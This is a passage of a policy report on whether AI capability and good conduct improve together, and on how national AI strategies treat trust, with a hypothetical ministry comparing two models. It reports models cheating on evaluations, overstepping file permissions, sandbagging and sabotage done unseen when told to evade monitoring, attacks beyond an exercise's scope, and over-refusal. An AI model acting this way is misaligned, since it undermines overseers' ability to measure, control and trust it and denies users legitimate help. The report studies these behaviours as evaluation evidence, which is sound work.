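| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of capability. When a model cheats on a task, METR can't tell whether it could have completed the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's capability, while counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks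 that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

The ministry's trial has the same problem. Suppose all ten of model A's oversteps and both of model B's happened in tasks the models completed.

| Treatment of oversteps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as success | 80% | 70% |
| Count them as failure | 70% | 68% |
| Discard those tasks | 78% | 69% |

Model A's lead shrinks from ten percentage points to two if the ministry counts tasks completed by breaking a rule as failures. Before paying more for the stronger model, officials therefore need to know how the supplier scored these tasks. A supplier that counts them as successes also has a reason not to correct the misconduct, because correcting it could lower the model's score.

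### When capability and conduct both improve

Instruction-tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions, was an early case in which usefulness and conduct improved together. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to continue text and often did not do what users asked. They trained it further on answers written by people, then on people's rankings of its own answers, and called the result InstructGPT.

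People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Training aimed at these improvements achieved what a much larger size had not, and for the largest InstructGPT model it took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

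However, people's preferences reflect both competence and commitment. A model might have ignored an instruction because it didn't understand it or because its training gave it no tendency to obey, and fixing either problem would raise its ranking. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can change conduct with few resources, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement was in commitment.

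GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. According to OpenAI, its success rate against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model, also rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker to improve its resistance, so the gain in capability may not have caused this improvement.

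The next release improved mainly in capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. Its results on most alignment tests were about the same. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also says that the new models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules, and that OpenAI therefore changed which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved over its conduct, had shown a similar pattern.

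A model's measured conduct may also improve because the model is getting better at avoiding detection. METR was partly reassured that Sol's misconduct was open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their misconduct. Astra received fewer flags than Sol, but OpenAI reports that it is also harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These tests don't show that Astra's better record is false, since they asked for evasion and OpenAI has not seen Astra conceal reasoning inside unrelated text. But they make that record weaker evidence of good conduct than the same record from a model that is easier to monitor.

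Capability could also improve conduct indirectly if capable models do alignment research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If such results hold up, a more capable model may find remedies for other models' faults that people would have missed or taken longer to find. But someone still has to assign it that work rather than capability research, and check that a remedy has changed a model's conduct and not only its test score.

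### The alignment tax and over-refusal

The alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up to make a model behave better. For example, InstructGPT's extra training at first made it worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the new training.

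Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in *Safety Tax*. When they gave safety training to models that work through problems in steps, the models became safer but worse at reasoning. Both studies compare a model before and after the extra training, so that training accounts for the loss. They don't show that the loss is unavoidable, and the remedy for InstructGPT suggests that part of it depends on the method.

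A developer can also use computing power for safeguards, as OpenAI does for its new monitoring. This makes each task more expensive, but it doesn't have to make the model worse at casework.

Models can also over-refuse, which means declining requests they should accept. In 2025, OpenAI tested how often two of Anthropic's models made false statements. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the models avoided false statements by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time, which made them much less useful. These models are old now, but officials can still check for over-refusal by asking both how often a model refuses proper requests and how often it accepts improper ones.

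| Model | Improper requests refused | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 of 10 | 27 of 90 |
| Permissive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Discerning | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |

Choosing between the cautious model and the permissive one means accepting more of one error to get less of the other. The discerning model is at least as good as both on each measure and better on at least one, which economists call a Pareto improvement. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors in this way, handling harmful requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones.

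Greater capability may help here, because telling a proper request from an improper one takes understanding. A model that recognises that a question about poisons comes from a worried parent can answer it without becoming more willing to help a poisoner. But this gain in competence would not correct a model that opens a file it already knows is off limits, as model A did in four of its tasks.

### What each comparison holds constant

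Ideally, researchers would change only capability and then measure conduct. None of these comparisons does that.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MASK scores of 27 models | Questions and scoring | Capability, developer, training methods |
| MASK with and without an honesty instruction | The model and the questions | The instruction |
| AISI's scope test | The test and the developer | Capability and safety training |
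| AISI's study of cheating | The kind of task and the monitoring | Capability, developer, safety training |
| METR's three estimates | The model and its attempts | The scoring rule |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT of the same size | The original model | Training on human feedback |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | The developer | Capability and probably much of the training |

The comparisons that keep the model the same show that developers can improve conduct without using a larger one. The comparisons between less and more capable models also involve different training, so they can't isolate the effect of capability on conduct. They do show that greater capability doesn't guarantee better conduct, since honesty, cheating and staying within scope each failed to improve in at least one comparison.

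A developer could better separate the effects of capability and safety training with two experiments. To measure how conduct changes with capability, it could train a small model and a large one on the same material, give both the same safety training, and count how often each tries to break a rule, including failed attempts. To measure how conduct changes with more safety training, it could keep the size fixed and double the effort on that training. Outsiders can't run either experiment on a frontier model because they don't control its training.

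The ministry can still make a smaller comparison before it pays for model A's successor, using the sample contract's test for updates. If the successor tries to open closed files as often as model A does, the ministry would be paying more for a model that completes more casework but is no better at staying within the files it is allowed to open.

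## Reading the aims of national strategies on frontier AI

If model A's successor completes more casework but keeps to its files no better, the ministry's officials may consult their country's AI strategy to decide whether the extra casework is worth paying for. They will probably find promises of trust, national values and success in international competition, often within a few pages of each other. To use the strategy, they have to work out how it relates these three aims.

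### Four relations between trust, values and competition

Governments connect them in at least four ways.

- Trust as a means to adoption: people and companies won't use AI they distrust, so a country that wants the benefits has to win their trust.
- Trust as a limit on the race: there are things the country won't do or allow, even if it falls behind as a result.
- Trust as a selling point: a country that is behind in capability hopes customers will choose its products because they are safer or better regulated.
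- A lead in capability as the condition for spreading values: the country that is ahead will set the standards that others follow, so it has to get ahead first.

These relations can lead the ministry to choose different models. If trust is only a means to adoption, the ministry should buy whichever model its caseworkers will use, which could be model A if nobody notices the oversteps. If staying within permissions is a limit, the ministry should buy model B even though it completes ten fewer tasks out of every 100. If trust is a selling point, B is the better choice when its good record helps a domestic supplier win customers abroad. If the country needs a lead in capability above all, officials could argue for A.

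Only the second relation requires the ministry to accept less capability for the sake of trustworthiness when doing so brings no other benefit. In the first and third, trust is valuable for its effect on users or customers, so the ministry loses its reason to pursue trust if they turn out not to care about it.

Readers can check which relations each strategy asserts between trustworthiness and capability, whose values it names, and whether it sets a target for trust or for trustworthiness. "By 2028, 60% of adults will say they trust AI" would be a target for trust, since it measures people's attitudes. A target for trustworthiness might be "By 2028, every model the government uses will have passed an independent test of whether it keeps to its permissions."

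### The United States

The fourth relation is central to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The introduction describes a race for global dominance and predicts that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The argument, with its unstated second step filled in, is roughly this:

1. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.
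2. Standards carry the values of the country that sets them.
3. So the United States needs the largest ecosystem if American values are to spread.

The first step concerns size, not capability. A country could have the best model and still lose influence if most of the world built its products on a cheaper one. The US administration seems to recognise this. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, includes a programme to export hardware, models, software, applications and standards together to allies, who might otherwise turn to America's rivals. The White House also wants leading American open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

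A government with a large market can spread some of its values through law without leading in AI capability. The EU wrote its AI Act while it was behind the United States in frontier AI, and American companies that sell in Europe have to comply with it.

The plan promotes American values, with free speech first among them. Its introduction uses "trustworthy" in a passage about ideological bias. According to that passage, AI systems shape how Americans get information, so they should pursue objective truth and not "social engineering agendas". The plan also calls for a federal centre to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The administration wants open models to be "founded on American values" and models for federal use to be free of top-down ideological bias. A supporter can hold both aims by treating free speech and the pursuit of truth as neutral, but a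 buyer in another country may see a choice between American and Chinese values.

The first relation appears in the chapter on adoption. The White House considers slow adoption, especially in large organisations, the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI. It blames this partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", and also on complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. Its remedies include letting companies test AI under a regulator's supervision and setting national standards for particular industries. The chapter also proposes measuring how much AI raises productivity, but not whether distrust falls.

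The plan comes closest to treating trustworthiness as a property of the model when it proposes research on interpretability, control and robustness. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and limits its use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is also an argument about adoption, but it doesn't depend on public opinion. A general who refuses to use an unpredictable model may be judging it correctly, and publicity wouldn't give him a reason to change his mind.

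The administration wants to stop people from misusing or stealing advanced AI and to watch for new risks, but it does not say how much of its lead the country should give up if a risk appears. The voluntary White House accord goes a little further by setting a limit on hacking.

Later federal documents mostly concern who may regulate. The 2025 plan said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws. On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national policy framework with light regulation and less power for the states. A single national rule would be cheaper for companies to follow than 50 state rules. But if Congress blocks the states' rules and puts little in their place, people who relied on those rules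 lose a reason to trust the products.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) combines three of the relations. The Commission calls trustworthy, human-centric AI pivotal for growth and crucial for preserving fundamental rights, so trust is a means to growth but closer to a limit where rights are concerned. It later claims that the AI Act ensures that European AI is safe, respects rights and is of the highest quality. It calls this quality "a selling point for European providers" and adds that the Act drives AI uptake.

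The Commission refers to EU values, democratic values and Europe's cultural diversity. It also admits that the EU trails the United States and China in data-centre capacity, and that only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI in 2024. Given that position, promoting trustworthiness is an attractive strategy for the EU because it already has the rules and doesn't have to wait for the computing power.

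The strategy works only if customers can recognise trustworthiness and will pay for it. A hospital in Brazil comparing a European model with an American one can easily see which makes fewer errors on its own records, but not which developer governed its data better, unless it trusts a certificate. American companies can earn the same certificate by complying with the Act, in which case it no longer distinguishes European products. Besides relying on this selling point, the Commission wants public buyers to prefer European suppliers in critical sectors, though partly to make Europe less dependent on other countries.

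In the plan, the Commission aims to at least triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to build up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. It sets no numerical target for trust but promises activities, mainly a service desk that answers companies' questions about the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) encourages companies and public bodies to take an "AI first policy" when they solve problems, while weighing benefits and risks. Nearly everything in its section "Ensuring trust in the European market" is about complying with the AI Act: the service desk, an online tool that tells companies whether the law applies to them, and further guidelines. This trust is mostly companies' confidence that they understand the law. Someone making a claim to a ministry that uses an AI model could distrust the model just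 as much after its supplier had received good legal advice.

The strategy's chapter on healthcare connects trust to evidence more directly. The Commission names limited trust among healthcare professionals as one barrier to using AI, along with poor data and a lack of skills. It plans a network of screening centres to test AI tools in real clinics, and guidance on checking a tool's performance locally and monitoring it once it is in use. A local check could show that a tool misses tumours at a particular hospital, which would justify the doctors' distrust. The Commission also wants medical devices to reach the market faster "without compromising safety". That phrase sets a limit, but a reader would need to know which safety checks the Commission considers dispensable to interpret it.

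The Commission wants European frontier models with cutting-edge capabilities that reinforce sovereignty and competitiveness "in a trustworthy and human centric manner". Capability is the aim, and trustworthiness describes how to pursue it. The strategy also promises a proposal for an investment target and creates an observatory to measure the effects of AI on industry and jobs. The description of the observatory doesn't mention measuring trust.

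By April 2026 the Commission was describing the first plan differently. In 2025 the last of the plan's five areas was regulatory compliance and simplification, but a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* calls the fifth pillar "trustworthy AI". None of the first-year milestones that the European Commission listed, such as 19 AI factories and €1 billion for uptake, measures trust, although the new name sounds like a broader aim. The plan remains in place, and the OECD's entry *EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2026), updated in July, still treats it as the parent of Apply AI.

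The old name also worried Torchio (2025), who warned in *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* that simplification could turn into deregulation and weaken the same rules the EU hoped to promote. The EU later postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but did not repeal them, which gives her warning some support.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government commissioned the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an independent report by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, and published it in January 2025. According to its official page, its recommendations are meant to raise growth and productivity and bring tangible benefits to citizens. In the foreword, the technology secretary warned that Britain could fall behind the United States and China, and wrote that it should lead in seizing AI's opportunities as it had led on AI safety. The government therefore treats safety as a past success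 that it wants to repeat in a different field.

In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the prime minister lists British values as "democracy, open commerce and the rule of law" and calls them crucial for the free exchange of ideas that AI needs to reach its potential. He expects these values to help the country succeed in AI, whereas the White House wants a lead in AI so that American values will spread. If he is right, a government that weakened those values to move faster would damage its chances in the AI race, which he describes as "speeding up".

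The UK government accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, including, according to techUK's *The UK's AI moment*, a 20-fold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. Under the recommendations, government departments' guidance to regulators should also "include a focus on enabling safe AI innovation", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A regulator could read that phrase as an instruction to make innovation safe, which is a reason to block unsafe products, or to make safe innovation easier, which is a reason to approve safe products faster. In the contents of its one-year progress report, the government groups regulation under a heading about enabling "safe and trusted AI development and adoption", which treats trust much as the first reading treats safety.

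In February 2025, a month after the plan, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A model that screened benefit claims unfairly would fall outside this narrower focus, even though the EU guidelines and the NIST framework treat fairness as part of trustworthiness.

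However, the institute's new name is a poor guide to its work on models' conduct. In 2026 it tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within an exercise and whether models cheat, and those tests were about conduct as much as about attacks from outside. An official who wants to know what the renaming changed should compare the institute's tests from before and after it, not just the names.

### China and Japan

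China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American plan. It presents AI as a public good for all countries, and its principles include respect for sovereignty, safety and controllability, fairness, inclusion and open cooperation. The plan is partly an offer to help developing countries build their own AI. That makes it a version of the third relation, with cooperation and respect for sovereignty as the selling points. It also has an element of the second relation, because controllability is one of its principles.

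If sovereignty is respected, each government decides which values its AI systems should follow, so China doesn't openly ask other countries to adopt Chinese values. But a Chinese model used abroad may carry some of the political limits that Chinese law imposes on providers at home. The White House wants to test for those limits, and a foreign ministry could run similar tests on American models.

China's domestic "AI Plus" policy, which its cabinet published in August 2025, is mainly about use. It aims for uptake of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with agents that regularly overstepped their permissions, as long as people kept using them.

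Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act relies on guidance and cooperation and sets no fines for companies that misuse AI. The government was responding to two problems it saw as related: Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. The Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, promises national revival through "trustworthy AI" and aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

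Raising the trustworthiness of AI is one of the four main policies in Japan's plan, alongside using AI, developing it and adapting society to it. Trustworthiness is therefore more prominent than in the American plan. But the plan's numerical target for the public is for 80% of people to eventually use AI. Japan could meet that target while people remained as uneasy about AI as before, leaving one of the two problems the government started with unsolved.

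### Whether trust leads to adoption

All of these governments want people to use more AI, and several expect trust to help. The full argument is that safeguards make AI more trustworthy, people notice the improvement, they trust AI more as a result, and they then use it more. The argument can fail at any of these steps, and surveys mostly test the last one, from trust to use.

The largest relevant survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the University of Melbourne carried out with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

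These figures imply that at least 20% of the sample used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. That is the share left if all of the 34% who didn't use AI regularly were among the 54% who were unwilling to trust it or undecided. The real share was probably higher, because some of the 34% must have been willing to trust AI but had no need for it. In Baier's terms, the regular users who weren't willing to trust AI only rely on it.

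Comparisons between countries fit the adoption argument better. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 72% of employees used it regularly at work. In advanced economies, the figures were 39% and 49%. But the populations also differ in age, income and kinds of work. Use may also lead to trust, because someone who has used a model for a year without trouble has a reason to trust it.

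Changes over time count against a simple version of the argument that trust drives use. The Melbourne survey included 17 countries that had also been surveyed in 2022. In those countries, the share of people who considered AI trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, while the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. Trust can't have driven that increase. More likely, the tools became much better and easier to get, and some employers told their staff to use them. Use might have grown faster still if trust hadn't fallen, but the survey can't show by how much.

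European businesses have also adopted AI quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Nothing suggests that trust in AI rose nearly as fast.

Trust may matter more for how people use AI than for whether they use it. A caseworker who distrusts the ministry's model may still open it every day, then redo all its work. The ministry would count her as a user but gain almost nothing from her use. Researchers could test this by surveying which tasks people hand over and how often they check the results. A strategy meant to secure the benefits of adoption should therefore aim for more than a high rate of use, and should include measuring whether people check too much or too little given how reliable their model is.

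### The case that safety speeds deployment

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, defend the adoption argument in an essay for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. They believe the country that puts AI to work across its economy will gain more than the one with slightly better models. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that models close to the frontier are good enough for most industrial work if companies use them widely. They add that democracies can't deploy AI widely without public trust, which requires safeguards, and they compare safety to the tracks that innovation runs on.

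The first part of the argument helps the ministry whatever the public thinks. If a model near the frontier can do most casework, the country may lose less by choosing model B over model A than talk of a race suggests.

Their evidence for the second part is a gap in trust. The Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations company, found in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and, by their account, in other Western democracies. They also say China is years ahead in deployment, with 18 fully automated port terminals and more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined.

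However, Klaassen and McDonald's own account of China offers other explanations for its lead. China has about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States, as well as abundant electricity and a government that directs industry from the top. A port authority can automate its cranes without asking whether the public trusts AI. They also think that the Chinese trust new technology because it has visibly improved their lives over the past two decades, which would mean that successful deployment produced at least some of the trust.

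China is also a difficult case for the claim that safeguards create trust, because by their account it has much weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties. They reply that a democracy couldn't copy China without backlash and lawsuits. This is plausible, but it limits the claim to democracies, so comparing China with the United States can't test it. Comparing democracies with stronger and weaker safeguards would be a better test, particularly if they had similar levels of income and industry.

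Klaassen and McDonald propose more specific remedies than most national strategies do. They want independent evaluation, attempts to find failures before a product's release, a say for citizens in how governments and companies use AI, and money to help workers whose jobs change. Evaluation and the search for failures could make AI more trustworthy, while the other two remedies could increase trust without changing any model, since a worker may oppose an excellent model because it threatens her job. Klaassen and McDonald accept that this approach may look slower at first.

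### The case that regulation slows deployment

The White House opposes onerous regulation of AI. Its plan quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said such regulation would unfairly benefit established companies and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". His point about established companies is serious. If compliance costs €200,000 a year, that is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells €100 million a year, but 20% for one that sells €1 million. A rule meant to make AI trustworthy could therefore leave customers with fewer suppliers.

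CADE's *Commission sets out AI Continent Action Plan to scale Europe's AI capacity* describes a gap between the EU's leadership in regulation and its slower use of AI. The timing makes it hard to attribute that gap to the AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, but none of its duties applied that year, so they can't have directly caused the 13.5% adoption rate for 2024. Companies may still have held back because they expected the duties, and older data protection laws may also have had an effect.

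The Commission's consultation supports a narrower version of the argument. Companies and other interested parties told the Commission that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to implementing the Act and slowed the uptake of AI. This complaint is about not knowing what a rule requires, which is different from the cost of meeting it. Clear guidance would help with the uncertainty without weakening any protection. Postponing the rule lowers costs temporarily but may prolong the uncertainty, because companies have to plan for duties that the EU has already changed once.

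The two cases therefore conflict less than they appear to. A rule could raise trust at a modest cost if it is clear and customers understand it, but a vague rule could delay products without reassuring anybody. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties may eventually provide some evidence. If AI spreads faster in recruitment, where those duties are on hold, than in comparable uses that were never going to have them, the expected burden was probably slowing adoption.

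Even if the adoption argument were entirely correct, it would not solve the ministry's problem. It would show that trust is useful, but a government that wants trust for its usefulness can settle for a model that people accept. The ministry would still need a limit to decide what to do about a popular model that opens closed files.

### The strategies compared

In the table, "central" means that much of the strategy's argument depends on the relation, and "partly" means that the relation appears in a weaker or narrower form. A dash means that the relation is not a main theme.

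| Strategy | Trust as a means to adoption | Trust as a limit on the race | Trust as a selling point | A lead as the condition for spreading values | Values it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: AI Action Plan | Partly: distrust is one cause of slow adoption | Partly: misuse and theft | – | Central | American values, free speech |
| EU: AI Continent Action Plan | Central | Partly: fundamental rights | Central | Partly: through rules as well as capability | EU and democratic values, cultural diversity |
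| EU: Apply AI Strategy | Central, mainly as clarity about the law | Partly: safety of medical devices | – | – | Human-centric AI, non-discrimination |
| UK: AI Opportunities Action Plan and response | Partly: "safe and trusted" adoption | – | Partly: a record of leading on safety | Reversed: values help the country succeed in AI | Democracy, open commerce, rule of law |
| China: Global AI Governance Action Plan | – | Partly: controllability | Partly: cooperation and respect for sovereignty | – | Sovereignty, fairness, inclusion |
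| China: "AI Plus" | – | Partly: safety and control | – | – | – |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act and Basic Plan | Central | Partly: guidance without fines | Partly: "trustworthy AI" as a route to revival | – | Trustworthiness |

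## Checking a strategy against its research, spending and decisions

A government can promise trustworthy AI without doing anything to achieve it. Before relying on such a promise to choose between models, the ministry's officials can check whether the government has done anything for trustworthiness that it wouldn't have done for capability alone.

### Four checks

- Budget: does the government set money aside for making AI more trustworthy, or for finding out whether it is?
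- Access: can the staff of a public institution test the most capable models, preferably before release?
- Milestone: has the government set a target that it would miss if models only got better at their tasks?
- Decision: when trust and speed conflicted, which did the government or the developer give up?

A rich country can pass the first three checks at little expense. The decision check is harder to pass just for show, because passing it means that someone loses time, money or performance. Even a decision in favour of speed shows that officials had to choose.

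### What the money pays for

The UK publishes unusually detailed figures. In its research budget, the British science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The money is to maintain current operations, according to a footnote. This meant a 9% cut followed by a flat budget, while the models that AISI tests became more capable. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the four-year total of £240 million was part of £2 billion for the country's AI action plan, so AISI's share was 12%. The government also promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that works with British companies.

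HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. If the institute spends all of it by the end of 2029/30, its four-year budget will rise by half, to £360 million.

The same announcement shows why officials should read past the headings. HM Treasury listed four items under "AI Security".

| Item | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
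| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems and developing technical standards |
| National vulnerability centre | £70m | Using AI to find weak points in infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to defend networks |

The items add up to £415 million, but only AISI's £120 million, or 29%, is mainly for finding out how AI systems behave. The other items mostly use AI to protect the country from other threats, and a more capable model would help with each item. A strict count should also include some money from elsewhere in the Budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue agents. HM Treasury explains that a £60 million procurement scheme covers healthcare as well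 as AI security and assurance. Only part of that money therefore counts.

ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, has allocated £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. DSIT plans to give the agency £1.22 billion over four years but lists no separate sum for the programme. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, the chair writes that the agency redirects funding when things don't work out. That is sensible for risky research, but it means the £59 million is not a promise to keep spending on safety.

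The EU's largest sums are for computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, backed by up to €10 billion of public money and intended to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Developers could use the gigafactories for safety research or to train a larger model, so the tender passes the budget check only if the Commission reserves some computing time for safety.

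### Who can test the models

The UK does well on the access check. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 records that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside a security exercise, which shows that this access produces evidence companies might prefer not to have published.

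The access depends on the developers' consent, though, and some of them also pay for British research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* states that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic also back the fund. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. There is no sign that any of this has softened AISI's findings, but a developer could become less helpful after a bad result, and if the relationship failed, the government would lose funding and credits as well as test access.

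The EU has a firmer basis for access because the AI Act lets the Commission require it when evaluating a general-purpose model. A developer can still avoid the requirement by not offering the model in the EU.

### Milestones that better performance would not meet

The Alignment Project's aims come close to passing the milestone check. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Building a model that completes more casework would answer neither question. But these research questions have no pass mark or date. AISI could turn the first into a milestone, such as "By 2029, when testers tell the strongest available model to evade our safeguards, fewer than one in 100 of its attempts will succeed."

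Safeguarded AI has a more exact aim: AI systems should produce work with a mathematical proof, which other software can check, that the work meets a safety specification. Even a brilliant answer would fail without a proof. The proof is only as good as the specification and the description of the world it relies on. For the ministry, an engineer could probably prove that a program never opens a file outside a given list. Proving that a letter doesn't mislead a claimant would be much harder, because someone would first have to define "mislead" mathematically.

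Switzerland's Apertus language model passes the check in a different way, through openness. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. A more accurate model with secret training data would not have met the aim of openness. But openness is a duty of the organisation, so the ministry would still have to test whether Apertus keeps to the caseworker's files.

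South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project sets targets for capability. The government supports competing groups of Korean companies, whose goal is to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Brookings reports that the science ministry also cites the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, which added four Korean models from the first half of 2026. The ministry counted eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China for all of 2025. A Korean company could help meet both targets with a model that ignored its instructions whenever they got in the way. The country's AI Basic Act deals with trust separately.

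The EU's frontier AI initiative is harder to judge. Unless the Commission says what a European frontier model must do to count as trustworthy, it could end up asking only for better performance.

### Choosing between trust and speed

In September 2026, American leaders disagreed openly about whether AI development should slow down for the sake of trust. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but CBS News and the Associated Press reported at the end of the month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump signed the White House accord on safety controls the same week, so he accepts safeguards that companies can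 adopt without slowing down.

The best argument for Trump's position is that an equal slowdown would affect the United States and China unequally. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of an interview with the Carnegie Endowment fellow, explains that the United States has based its strategy on very advanced AI, while China is catching up in chipmaking and in putting AI to use. Leicht doubts that Washington would accept a pause or that Beijing would offer enough in return.

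This argument applies to slowing the whole industry. It applies much less to holding back one faulty model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because competitors' models stay on sale and the country keeps most of its lead. Officials should not take the companies' calls for everyone to slow down as proof of restraint, since a company gives up nothing by making such a call until others agree. OpenAI's shelved release and Anthropic's six-week delay in training are better evidence.

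Smaller decisions can show a strategy just as clearly. The developers of Apertus left out text from websites that had asked not to have their content used, including text collected before the request. They gave up training data that would probably have helped performance.

The table applies the checks to the five programmes. A dash means the programme's published sums and aims don't provide an answer. The EU's entries for access and decision concern EU law as a whole.

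| Programme | Budget | Access | Milestone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and its Alignment Project | £240m over four years, plus £120m; over £27m in grants | By agreement with developers | Research questions without a pass mark | – |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | – | Work that comes with a proof of safety | – |
| EU frontier AI initiative | Mainly computing power | The AI Act gives a right to it | "Trustworthy", without a test | The EU postponed its high-risk duties |
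| Apertus | – | Full access to its own model | Published data and methods | Left out data for the sake of consent |
| South Korea's sovereign models | Support for competing companies | – | None; the targets are for performance | – |

### What "research depth" means

Countries that can't outspend the United States or China often expect research depth, meaning basic science, talent and long-term funding, to make up for it. Chatham House, a think tank in London, advises such countries to rely on human capital, research institutions and partnerships because the two largest powers leave little room at the frontier. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI. He says it needs eight layers, including one for research and education and one for AI safety frameworks.

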